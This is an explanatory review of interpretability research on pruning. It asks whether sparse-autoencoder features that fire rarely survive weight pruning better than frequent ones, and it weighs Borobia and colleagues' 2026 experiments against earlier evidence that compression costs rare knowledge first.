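# Which features survive neural network pruning, and whether pruning favours generic or specialised ones

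## What pruning removes and how features are counted

Neural network pruning makes a trained network smaller by setting some of its weights to zero. The weights are the numbers by which each layer multiplies its inputs. A language model can have billions of them, and zeros save storage and, on suitable hardware, time. Engineers usually judge a pruned network by how well it still does its task. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such networks, ask which of the network's features survive. A feature, loosely, is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a passage being in French. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, reported that features that seldom fire survive pruning far better than features that fire often, and interpreted this to mean that pruning destroys generic features and keeps specialised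 ones.

It is hard to say in advance whether this should be true, because pruning never acts on a feature directly. Take a layer that multiplies its input x_in by a weight matrix W to produce activations x, the list of numbers that it passes on. Pruning changes W to W + ΔW, where ΔW cancels the removed weights and is zero everywhere else. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, write the new activations as

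x′ = x + ΔW · x_in

Pruning affects a feature only through that extra term, which depends on both the removed weights and the current input. A feature draws on many weights, which it usually shares with many other features. Frequent features could survive because the weights behind them are large or carry strong signals, so a sensible pruning rule keeps those weights. But frequent features may instead be more vulnerable because they draw on so many shared weights that almost any removal disturbs them, which is roughly the explanation Borobia and colleagues favour.

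### How much goes, and in what pieces

Pruning sparsity is the share of weights that are zero after pruning. How many weights a network can lose without becoming less accurate depends heavily on whether it is retrained. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Pool and colleagues (2015) trained a network, removed every weight below a threshold, and retrained the rest. By repeating the pruning and retraining, they cut AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without losing accuracy. Without retraining, they could remove only about half of the weights before accuracy began to fall.

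Retraining a model with billions of weights takes a lot of compute, so most work on language models uses one-shot pruning, which removes all the chosen weights from a trained model at once, without retraining. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) uses the term differently, to mean a single round of pruning followed by retraining. Borobia and colleagues pruned in one shot and did not retrain, so their result describes a network with unrepaired damage.

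The usual measure of that damage is perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better, and a model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

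One-shot pruning methods work reasonably well at 50–60% sparsity but fail badly at higher levels. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, has a perplexity of 5.47 on a standard Wikipedia test before pruning. One-shot pruning to 90% raises this to 6,477, so any features that survive belong to a model that can no longer predict text. Fine-tuning all the remaining weights then lowers the perplexity to 31.27.

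Unstructured pruning removes single weights anywhere in the network. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as neurons, the filters of an image network or the attention heads of a language model. *CAST* (2025) describes a trade-off between performance and speed. Unstructured pruning usually lowers performance less, but ordinary hardware has trouble using the scattered zeros to run faster. Structured pruning suits the hardware but often lowers performance. Semi-structured pruning is a compromise that fixes how many weights may remain in each small group. *SparseDecoding* (2026) gives the general form, N:M sparsity, which keeps N nonzero weights in every group of M.

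Removing a neuron cuts off every signal that passed through it, whereas removing scattered weights leaves nearly every neuron in place but changes what it computes. The claim about rare features is about removing scattered weights.

### Two rules for choosing weights

Magnitude pruning scores each weight W_ij, which connects input j to output i, by its absolute value, |W_ij|, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. It can compare weights within each layer or across the whole network; Borobia and colleagues used one threshold for all linear layers.

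The weakness of this rule is that a small weight on a large input can matter more than a large weight on a small one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, point out that in large language models a few inputs can be about a hundred times larger than the rest. Their rule, Wanda, scores each weight as

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

where ‖X_j‖ is the norm of input j over a sample of text: square its value on every token, add up the squares, take the square root. Wanda then removes the lowest scores within each row of the matrix, so that every output loses the same share of its weights. Because the norm adds up over tokens, an input that is large on only a handful of them may still score low, which is one reason to expect the choice of rule to matter for rare features.

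A made-up layer with four inputs and two outputs shows how far the rules can diverge. Both remove half of the eight weights.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the input | 1 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Weights to output 1 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weights to output 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Wanda scores, output 1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Wanda scores, output 2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
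| After magnitude pruning, output 1 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.6 |
| After magnitude pruning, output 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| After Wanda, output 1 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| After Wanda, output 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |

Magnitude pruning removes the weights of size 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. This disconnects input 3, the strongest of the four inputs, and leaves output 2 with a single connection. Wanda keeps both weights on input 3 and removes all weights on inputs 1 and 4, including the largest weight in the matrix, 0.9.

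The squares of the weights that magnitude pruning removes add up to 0.30, compared with 1.42 for Wanda, so magnitude pruning changes the weights less. But it changes the outputs more if the inputs are uncorrelated. In that case, the squared change in the outputs is the sum of the squared Wanda scores of the removed weights, which is 3.45 for magnitude pruning and 1.42 for Wanda.

Real models show the same ordering. When Sun and colleagues pruned LLaMA-7B to 50%, its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 46.9% with magnitude pruning and to 54.2% with Wanda. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) introduced a more elaborate one-shot method that also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each removal.

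### Why a feature is not a neuron

Surviving features are hard to count because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In their account, a feature is a direction in the space of activations, and a network can store more features than it has neurons by letting the directions overlap slightly, which they call superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when there are more features than neurons, some neurons must serve several features. It also notes that some features have a more complicated shape than a single direction, so treating features as directions is an approximation.

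The standard measure of overlap is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

When features overlap, one active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too. This interference matters little when features are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave one dimension each to the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, it stored all five as a pentagon. They call this absence "sparsity", which here does not refer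 to zeroed weights. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.31, and the network can filter out interference of that size. They say it is unclear how much these results carry over to real networks.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) infers that rare features are the likely candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. This is in slight tension with the hypothesis of Borobia and colleagues that rare features survive because the weights behind them overlap less. The two ideas can both be true, since overlap between directions differs from overlap between weights. But superposition alone gives no reason to expect rare features to withstand pruning better.

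### What a sparse autoencoder does

To identify features that share neurons, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. From here on, "feature" means an entry in that dictionary, unless the text says neuron, filter or attention head. Borobia and colleagues used a design called TopK, which works as follows in their SAE for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model.

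1. The SAE takes the activations at one layer for one token, 1,152 numbers, and rescales them to a mean of zero and a variance of one. Call the result x.
2. An encoder computes a score for each of 9,216 features, W_enc · x + b_enc.
3. The TopK step keeps the 64 largest scores and sets all the others to zero. The result is z, the list of feature activations.
4. A decoder rebuilds the activations as x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is one feature's decoder direction, so x̂ is a sum of 64 directions, each multiplied by the activation of its feature, plus a constant.

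Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Instead of a fixed limit of 64, earlier SAEs used a penalty on the total size of the activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, preferred TopK partly because that penalty shrinks every activation towards zero. Both designs commonly produce dead features, which *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines as entries that never activate on any input. Survival figures leave out dead features because they cannot meaningfully be said to survive pruning or not.

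The fraction of variance unexplained measures how well an SAE reconstructs activations. It is the average squared error of the reconstruction divided by the error of always guessing the mean activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the mean. Borobia and colleagues' SAEs averaged 0.367 on the unpruned Gemma 3 1B, which means their features left more than a third of the variance in the activations unexplained. The score can improve even when pruning badly damages the model. With Wanda at 60% sparsity, the SAEs trained on the pruned model scored 0.241, although the model's perplexity had risen from 64 to about 110,000.

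### How often a feature fires

A feature fires on a token when its activation is above zero. Its firing rate is the share of tokens on which that happens:

firing rate = (number of tokens with z_j > 0) / (number of tokens)

The design of a TopK SAE fixes its average firing rate. Every token activates 64 of the 9,216 features, so the mean rate is 64 / 9,216, or 0.69%, regardless of the text or how pruning has changed the model. On the 300,000 tokens that Borobia and colleagues kept for evaluation, features fire about 2,080 times on average. Because the mean is fixed, any feature that fires on a tenth of all tokens must be balanced by others that fire far less than 0.69% of the time.

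Which features count as "rare" therefore depends on the study. Borobia and colleagues sort the features of each dictionary into five equal groups by firing rate and compare the groups. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) measures only features that fire on more than one token in a thousand, which may exclude features in Borobia and colleagues' rarest group.

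A rare feature is also not necessarily specialised. Firing rate measures how often a feature fires, while "generic" and "specialised" describe whether it serves many kinds of input or one narrow kind. A feature that fires only on the last token of a document is rare, firing about once in a thousand tokens, but it is generic because it fires on cookery and case law alike. A feature that fires on the indentation of Python programs is specialised, even if it fires often because the test text is mostly Python. If the test text were novels instead, the same feature would be rare.

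### Comparing features before and after

Researchers have two ways to check whether a feature survives pruning. One is to train a new dictionary, called a retrained SAE, on the pruned model and look for matching features. Borobia and colleagues scale every decoder direction to length one and compute the cosine similarity of every pair across the two dictionaries. They count a feature as surviving if it and a feature in the new dictionary are mutual nearest neighbours (each is the other's closest match) with a similarity of at least 0.7, which is an angle of about 46° or less. Two random directions in 1,152 dimensions typically have a similarity of around 0.03 in absolute value, so a match at 0.7 is not due to chance, but the feature's direction may still have changed considerably.

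The other method is to keep the unpruned model's dictionary, a frozen SAE, and feed it the activations of both models on the same tokens. Duan does this mainly to study quantization (storing weights with fewer digits), with magnitude pruning as a comparison. Each feature is scored by the correlation between its activations before and after. It counts as surviving above 0.9, degraded from 0.5 to 0.9, and damaged below 0.5. When Duan pruned Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to 17.5% sparsity, 61% of the features scored above 0.9 and only 0.3% fell below 0.5, so the share reported as lost could be 39% or 0.3%, depending on the cut-off.

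Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, compared frozen and retrained SAEs on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, pruned with Wanda to 50%. The frozen SAE reconstructed the pruned activations nearly as well as the retrained one. This supports the reliability of the frozen dictionary as a whole more than that of any single feature in it. In their 2026 paper, Gupte and colleagues warn that an overall score of 0.99 is compatible with one feature in twenty behaving wrongly.

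If the SAE is retrained after pruning, some differences between the two dictionaries may come from the second training run rather than from pruning. A frozen SAE has no entry for a feature that exists only in the pruned model, and correlation does not detect that a feature has weakened if it fires on the same tokens at half its former strength. The two methods can also disagree about whether a feature survived. If pruning rotates the direction for French text by 50°, the cosine similarity is 0.64, below the 0.7 threshold for a match, but the frozen encoder may still fire on the same French tokens.

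## The case that rare features survive and frequent ones are destroyed

The main evidence that pruning favours rare features comes from one set of experiments published by Borobia and colleagues in March 2026. They pruned three small language models, trained new SAEs on the pruned versions, and checked which features of the unpruned models still had a match. Rare features had a match far more often than frequent ones, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. The evidence for their explanation of the gap is much weaker, because they measured none of the things it depends on.

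### The experiment

Borobia and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The last number in each name is the approximate number of weights in billions. They call these three model families, though two are successive generations of Gemma. They recorded activations in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, at layer 12 of the Gemma models and layer 8 of Llama. They also tried to study Gemma 3 at layer 18, but both runs failed because some activations grew too large for the 16-bit number format.

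They studied Gemma 3 most thoroughly, using both magnitude pruning and Wanda at 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% sparsity. They pruned Gemma 2 with both methods to 30% and 50%, and Llama with Wanda to 30% and with both methods to 50%. This gives 17 pruned models to compare with three unpruned ones.

They measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard test set of Wikipedia articles. All the other text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They computed Wanda's input norms on 300,000 tokens of it, trained the SAEs on 1.5 million and evaluated on a separate 300,000, in passages of 256 tokens. Each SAE had eight times as many features as the activations had dimensions, or 9,216 features for Gemma 3, 18,432 for Gemma 2 and 16,384 for Llama. Training ran for 20,000 steps, or 12,000 for Llama according to their appendix. They trained three to five SAEs per model, each from a different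 seed, and used seed 0 as the reference when comparing models.

They then sorted the features of each unpruned model's SAE into the five firing-rate groups, matched them against the features of the SAE trained on each pruned model, and calculated the share of each group that survived at the 0.7 threshold. A feature's group depends only on its firing rate in the unpruned model, so a rare feature still counts as rare even if pruning makes it fire constantly.

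### Survival overall

Wanda preserved more features overall than magnitude pruning did. In Gemma 3 at 20% sparsity, 83.9% of features survived Wanda and 73.2% survived magnitude pruning. The figures were 66.9% and 52.1% at 30% sparsity, and 17.3% and 1.2% at 60%. In Llama at 50% sparsity, 71.1% survived Wanda and 51.1% survived magnitude pruning. Borobia and colleagues put the most stress on Gemma 2 at 30% sparsity, where Wanda preserved 79.4% and magnitude pruning 21.3%, a ratio of 3.7.

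One would expect the model that keeps more of its features to be the better model, and Borobia and colleagues do write that Wanda consistently outperformed magnitude pruning at the same sparsity. Their own perplexity table contradicts this for Gemma 3:

| Gemma 3 1B (unpruned perplexity 64) | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | 94 | 333 | 4,472 | over 1,000,000 | over 1,000,000 |
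| Wanda | 286 | 822 | 9,315 | 34,020 | 110,751 |

With 20% or 30% of the weights removed, the Wanda model kept more features than the magnitude-pruned model but had two and a half to three times its perplexity. Wanda had the lower perplexity only at 50% and 60%, where neither model was usable. So the survival score does not track how well the model works, at least here. It is also surprising that Wanda quadrupled the model's perplexity by removing a fifth of its weights, since Sun and colleagues found it clearly better than magnitude pruning on LLaMA-7B. Perhaps Gemma 3 is unusually badly suited to Wanda, or perhaps the implementation was faulty.

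Gemma 2 has a different problem, which is that its perplexity was 410 before any pruning. Borobia and colleagues call this anomalously high and attribute it partly to their short passages. Duan measured a similar perplexity of 459 for the unpruned Gemma 2 2B, using separate blocks of 256 tokens. With overlapping windows of 2,048 tokens it was 46, although that test also used a different implementation of the model. The high starting value therefore probably reflects how Borobia and colleagues measured perplexity more than any defect in the model.

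### Rare features against frequent ones

The table below gives survival rates for the rarest and most frequent fifths of features in the nine conditions that Borobia and colleagues report in detail. The perplexities are also from their report. The gap is the difference between the two survival rates, in percentage points.

| Model and unpruned perplexity | Pruning | Perplexity after | Rarest fifth | Most frequent fifth | Gap | Ratio |
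|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B (64) | Magnitude, 30% | 333 | 76.0% | 14.6% | 61.4 | 5.2 |
| | Wanda, 30% | 822 | 85.2% | 35.1% | 50.1 | 2.4 |
| | Magnitude, 50% | over 1,000,000 | 22.5% | 0.1% | 22.4 | 225 |
| | Wanda, 50% | 34,020 | 65.2% | 0.6% | 64.6 | 109 |
| Gemma 2 2B (410) | Magnitude, 30% | 2,359 | 26.5% | 13.0% | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| | Wanda, 30% | 489 | 86.7% | 55.0% | 31.7 | 1.6 |
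| Llama 3.2 1B (17.7) | Wanda, 30% | 20.9 | 95.7% | 56.5% | 39.2 | 1.7 |
| | Wanda, 50% | 53.1 | 91.3% | 22.9% | 68.4 | 4.0 |
| | Magnitude, 50% | 2,583 | 77.2% | 1.5% | 75.7 | 51 |

The rarest features survive better than the most frequent ones in every row, often by a very wide margin, but the largest gaps are in models that no longer work. An engineer might use Llama after Wanda pruning at 30%, since its perplexity rose only from 17.7 to 20.9, and Gemma 2 also stayed fairly close to its original perplexity under the same pruning. More than half of the most frequent features survived in both models, so "destroyed" is too strong a word for what happens to frequent features under pruning that leaves a model usable.

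The ratios also exaggerate the difference. The ratio of 225 for Gemma 3 is 22.5% divided by 0.1%. Each group has about 1,843 features, so 0.1% is one or two features. With one survivor the exact ratio would be about 415, and with two it would be about 207. The gap in that row is only 22.4 percentage points, the second smallest in the table, because magnitude pruning at 50% destroyed most of the rare features as well.

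Borobia and colleagues plot survival rates for the three middle frequency groups without giving the numbers, but the five groups are equal in size, so their rates should average out to the overall figure. In Gemma 2 after Wanda pruning at 30%, overall survival was 79.4%, which implies an average of about 85% for the middle groups, almost the same as the 86.7% for the rarest group. Only 55.0% of the most frequent fifth survived, so that group accounts for nearly all of the loss relative to the rarest features. The loss is less concentrated in Llama after magnitude pruning at 50%, where survival was 77.2% for the rarest group, about 59% for the middle three and 1.5% for the most frequent.

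The same calculation is possible for seven of the nine rows. In six of them, survival drops more from the middle groups to the most frequent group than from the rarest group to the middle. The exception is Gemma 3 pruned with Wanda at 50% sparsity. So it would be more accurate to say that the most frequent features survive poorly than that rare features survive especially well, and an explanation should perhaps start with what is unusual about features that fire very often.

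### What the statistics can show

To summarise each condition, Borobia and colleagues use the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. Rank the five groups by firing rate and again by survival, and let d be the difference between a group's two ranks. For five groups,

ρ = 1 − (sum of d²) / 20

A correlation of −1.0 means that survival fell at every step from the rarest group to the most frequent, which happened in 11 of the 17 conditions. The correlation was −0.8 or lower in 15 of the 17. The paper describes the other two as edge cases in which pruning destroyed nearly all features whatever their firing rate. This does not quite fit its later statement that rare features did better in every condition.

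A correlation over five points cannot be very significant. There are 120 ways to order five groups. One gives −1.0 and one gives +1.0, so the smallest possible two-tailed p-value is 2/120, or 0.017, which is the reported value. Eight orderings give −0.8 or lower, so a correlation of −0.8 has a two-tailed p-value of 16/120, or 0.13. At the usual 0.05 threshold, only the 11 perfect correlations are significant on their own.

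The 17 conditions are also not independent tests. All ten Gemma 3 comparisons start from the same unpruned dictionary, sorted into the same five groups. The four Gemma 2 comparisons share a second dictionary, and the three Llama comparisons share a third. If frequent features in the Gemma 3 dictionary were hard to match for a reason unrelated to pruning, the same ordering would appear in all ten comparisons.

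Still, the pattern is very unlikely to be noise. Reducing each group to a single rank ignores its size, which is at least 1,843 features. If features were independent, the standard error of a group's survival rate would be at most about 1.2 percentage points, while the gap in Gemma 3 after 30% magnitude pruning is 61 points. Systematic error is a more serious worry, and no p-value can rule it out. Training an SAE twice on the same unpruned model, from different seeds, gives dictionaries that match on fewer than 4% of their features, so the training procedure itself can make features look lost.

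### Predicting which features survive

Borobia and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict survival from the logarithm of the firing rate and the pruning sparsity. Its AUC was 0.796, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen case that survived above a randomly chosen case that did not. Changing the cosine similarity threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 or 0.8 gave AUCs of 0.807 and 0.809. A higher firing rate lowered the predicted chance of survival at all three thresholds.

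The AUC of 0.8 probably does not apply to single features. The predicted outcome is a "survival rate" above 0.5, but in a single comparison a feature either has a match or does not, so it has no survival rate. The reported accuracies of 69.5%, 76.8% and 83.2% also correspond to 66, 73 and 79 correct answers out of 95, which is 19 sets of five. The model therefore appears to have been fitted to the firing-rate groups, each a fifth of the dictionary. If so, the AUC measures how well the model predicts the survival of a whole group, and its predictions for individual features would probably be worse.

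The model also leaves out the pruning rule, even though in Gemma 2 at 30% the choice of rule changed overall survival from 21% to 79%. Borobia and colleagues report no test on models or conditions excluded from the fit, so a forecast for a fourth language model could be much less accurate.

### Has anyone repeated it?

No published study seems to have repeated the experiment with retrained SAEs. Gupte and colleagues kept their SAEs frozen in their 2026 study of pruning, and they list retraining them on the pruned model as future work. Borobia and colleagues say they have released their code, result tables and a notebook that reruns everything, and they offer the trained SAEs on request. With models this small, repeating the experiment should not take much compute.

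They also describe their work as the first systematic study of its kind. It may be the first to cover such a range of models, pruning rules and sparsities, but Gupte and colleagues had already compared SAEs for original and pruned models in July 2025.

Duan comes closest to replicating the original experiment. It tests the same layer, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, but uses a frozen SAE and only 16% magnitude pruning. Duan split the features into ten groups by firing rate and counted a feature as surviving if its correlation reached 0.9. The share of features that failed to survive rose with firing rate, both in Gemma 2 2B and in Pythia-70M. This is useful support because the SAE was not retrained, so a second training run cannot explain the result.

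The support is limited, though, because Duan's minimum firing rate excludes the rarest features, and pruning weakened frequent features more often than it destroyed them. Of 7,144 features in Gemma 2, 61% scored between 0.5 and 0.9 and only 17 scored below 0.5. Duan regards this as the same pattern that Borobia and colleagues found, but attributes it to the strength of a feature's signal rather than to shared weights.

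### The explanation and its three premises

Borobia and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis. It has three premises:

- Features that fire often are generic. They encode things like common syntactic patterns and tokens that frequently occur together, while rare features encode specialised information.
- Generic features depend on weights that many other features also use. Specialised features depend on weights with less overlap.
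- Dependence on shared weights makes a feature vulnerable, because pruning is less likely to disrupt all of a specialised feature's weights at once.

If all three were true, pruning would act as what they call implicit feature selection, removing generic features and leaving specialised ones. But they measured none of the three. The experiment establishes only how often features fire and whether they have a match after pruning, so this explanation of how the two are linked is conjecture.

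They don't report looking at the text on which frequent features fire, or even checking whether each feature fires across many subjects, so they haven't shown that these features are generic.

The claim about overlapping weights would take more work to test. A feature in the residual stream at layer 12 depends on weights in all the layers up to that point. One would have to estimate how much each of those weights contributes to each feature, then check whether frequent features have more of their important weights in common than rare ones do. This would be laborious but possible for a few hundred features, and we would learn much more about the mechanism from it than from testing another sparsity level.

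The weakest part of the argument is the claim that sharing weights makes features more vulnerable. If ten features use the same weight, removing it damages all ten, but each loses one weight, just as it would if no other feature used it. Sharing therefore doesn't obviously increase the damage to any one feature.

The number of weights a feature depends on might matter, but depending on more weights can easily help a feature survive. If half of all weights are pruned at random, a feature that gets its signal from four equal weights has a one in sixteen chance of losing all of them. A feature that depends equally on 400 weights will almost certainly lose some, but it will nearly always keep between 42% and 58% of its signal. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a feature that shrinks evenly in this way would still have a match. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting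 and Explanation Reliability* (2026) similarly argues that frequent diseases in medical images have more redundant representations and withstand pruning better.

This toy calculation shows that "many shared weights" is not an explanation by itself, but it does not refute the hypothesis, because real pruning rules do not choose weights at random. Borobia and colleagues would also need to explain why magnitude pruning and Wanda tend to remove the weights behind frequent features, or why losing some of those weights changes a frequent feature's direction so much, and they do neither.

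### Winning tickets

Borobia and colleagues connect the result to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a much smaller subnetwork, the "winning ticket", that can match the performance of the whole when trained on its own. They suggest that rare features may belong to specialised circuits inside the winning ticket, so they survive when pruning uncovers it. Frequent features may represent generic processing that the remaining weights can carry out differently. Their directions would change and they would lose their matches, but the model would still do the same work.

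But most of these pruned models are not winning tickets. A ticket has to match the original network after training, and Borobia and colleagues did no training after pruning. They acknowledge that retraining could change their results, since it would let the model reorganise its features. Without retraining, magnitude pruning at 30% raised Gemma 3's perplexity from 64 to 333. Only Llama and Gemma 2 after Wanda pruning at 30% come at all close to matching their originals, and both still kept more than half of their most frequent features.

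The lottery-ticket reading also undercuts the headline claim that pruning removes generic features and keeps specialised ones. If the pruned model still carries out the generic processing by other means, pruning has only changed the directions in which the model represents it. Establishing this would require a test of function, which matching decoder directions cannot provide.

### The practical advice

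Borobia and colleagues recommend that engineers who care about interpretability choose Wanda over magnitude pruning. They say engineers can keep using SAEs trained on the unpruned model after pruning with Wanda, at least at moderate sparsity. They also recommend checking the firing rates of important features, such as those relevant to safety, before pruning, because features in the two most frequent groups are most at risk.

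There is decent support for choosing Wanda to preserve features. In Gemma 3, however, that choice would have produced a worse model at 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity, so anyone following the advice should also measure perplexity.

The advice about firing rates is riskier. Borobia and colleagues write that the two rarest groups of features are robust up to 40–50% sparsity, but their own figures include clear exceptions. Magnitude pruning at 30% left only 26.5% of the rarest features in Gemma 2, and at 50% it left 22.5% in Gemma 3. By this measure, either model would probably have lost a given rare safety feature. Even finding a match for the feature after pruning would be limited reassurance, because they found that ablating well-matched features affected the model's output no more than ablating poorly matched ones. Anyone who needs a particular feature to work after pruning would do better to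 test it in the pruned model than to predict whether it survives from how often it fires.

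## The case that compression costs rare and specialised knowledge first

Years before Borobia and colleagues looked for SAE features in pruned models, other researchers tested what compressed networks could still do. They mostly found that the networks still handled common cases but failed on unusual ones. These tests measure the answers a network gives, so they don't directly contradict a result about features. But if pruning kept specialised features and destroyed generic ones, it would be odd for specialised knowledge to disappear first.

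The usual explanation is redundancy. Common material appears thousands of times in training, in many contexts, and the network ends up with several ways of producing the right answer. Rare material appears only a few times, and the network may store it in just one place. Suppose pruning destroys each stored copy of a fact with a probability of 30%, independently of the others. It then has a 9% chance of destroying both copies of a fact stored twice, but less than one chance in 10,000 of destroying every copy of a fact stored eight times.

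Wanda could make this worse, because the small sample of text on which it measures inputs is unlikely to mention any particular obscure fact.

The assumption that networks store fewer copies of rare material is plausible, but the copies are hard to count. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) supports it with estimates by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that language models store about two bits of knowledge per weight if they see each item 1,000 times in training, but only one bit if they see it 100 times. These estimates are consistent with the assumption but don't establish it, because a model that stores half as much in the same number of weights may have learned fewer facts, with as many copies of each.

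### Pruned image classifiers

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, asked whether a small drop in average accuracy hides larger losses on particular images. They trained 30 networks from scratch at each of four sparsities, removing the smallest weights gradually during training, and compared them with unpruned networks. The table gives their results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

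| Pruning sparsity | Average accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | Images with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

The third column counts classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average. Some of them gained relative to the average, but the losses were much larger than the gains, so a minority of classes accounted for most of the lost accuracy. The last column counts the test images, out of 50,000, for which the most common prediction differed between the pruned and unpruned networks.

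The figures for light pruning are weaker evidence than they look. With 1,000 classes and a significance threshold of 0.05, about 50 classes would pass by chance, so 68 is not much more than chance would produce. Hooker and colleagues also tested networks whose weights they had rounded to 16-bit numbers. Rounding hardly changes a network and left accuracy at 76.65%, but it changed the answer for 2,019 images, more than 30% pruning did. Most of the changes at 30% and 50% pruning are therefore probably ordinary variation between training runs, though the effects at 70% and 90% are too large to explain that way.

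The affected images were hard even for an unpruned network, which classified only 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of the whole test set. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people, who did not know which images pruning had affected, to describe 1,230 images. The affected images were much more likely than unaffected ones to require a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab (44% against 9%). They also more often showed several objects (59% against 40%) or had a wrong or inadequate label (20% against 9%).

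Not all of this clearly counts as rare knowledge. When an image has two plausible labels, the unpruned networks are already nearly split, so a small disturbance can change the majority answer. The stronger evidence about rarity comes from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where Hooker and colleagues report that rare attributes were over-represented among the affected images.

They also pruned their networks during training, so the remaining weights could adapt. Their results show what a network loses even when it can adjust to having fewer weights. One-shot pruning, as in Borobia and colleagues' experiment, damages the network without letting it adapt.

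Later studies of underrepresented groups have had mixed results. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) cites some in which compression consistently raised errors on such groups and others in which moderate quantization made models fairer.

### Facts before skills

The clearest evidence from language models that pruning removes specialised knowledge first comes from *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023). They compared a model's ability to recall facts from training with its ability to use information in the prompt. They pruned four models with 13 to 33 billion weights using SparseGPT, and measured how much they could prune before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

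| Task | Where the answer comes from | Highest acceptable sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, question alone | Training | 30% |
| WebQuestions, question alone | Training | 40% |
| TriviaQA, with a supporting passage | Prompt or training | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions, with a supporting passage | Prompt or training | 60% |
| Questions with a passage that gives a made-up answer | Prompt only | 70% |
| Learning a classification rule from 32 examples | Prompt only | 60–70% |

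Using the prompt is one of a language model's most generic abilities, since nearly every task needs it, while a fact about one novelist is very specialised knowledge. Pruning's effect on behaviour was therefore the opposite of what Borobia and colleagues propose, and the difference was large.

One objection is that copying an answer from a passage is easier than remembering it, so models can still do it after more pruning. Jin and colleagues tested a version of this objection by making the classification task harder until the unpruned models could barely learn it, and the pruned models still kept up. They did not run an equivalent test on the question-answering tasks, where the objection remains reasonable.

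The same split appeared without pruning. Jin and colleagues compared separately trained models from the OPT family and found that accuracy on recalled facts fell by more than 5% between the model with 30 billion weights and the one with 13 billion. When the prompt included a supporting passage, a model with 6.7 billion weights was good enough. This suggests that the loss comes from having fewer weights and has little to do with how a pruning rule chooses them. Jin and colleagues conjecture that the number of weights needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of independent facts, while a small set of weights may handle many kinds of learning from the prompt.

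They also separately pruned LLaMA-13B's feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own, and its attention layers, which move information between tokens. Removing 60% of the feed-forward weights lowered accuracy on TriviaQA 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. On the classification task, the two had about the same effect. The feed-forward layers hold roughly twice as many weights in this model, so part of the difference may come from removing more weights in total.

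Jin and colleagues did not sort the facts by rarity. Trivia questions can be about very famous people, and a specialised fact need not be rare in the training data.

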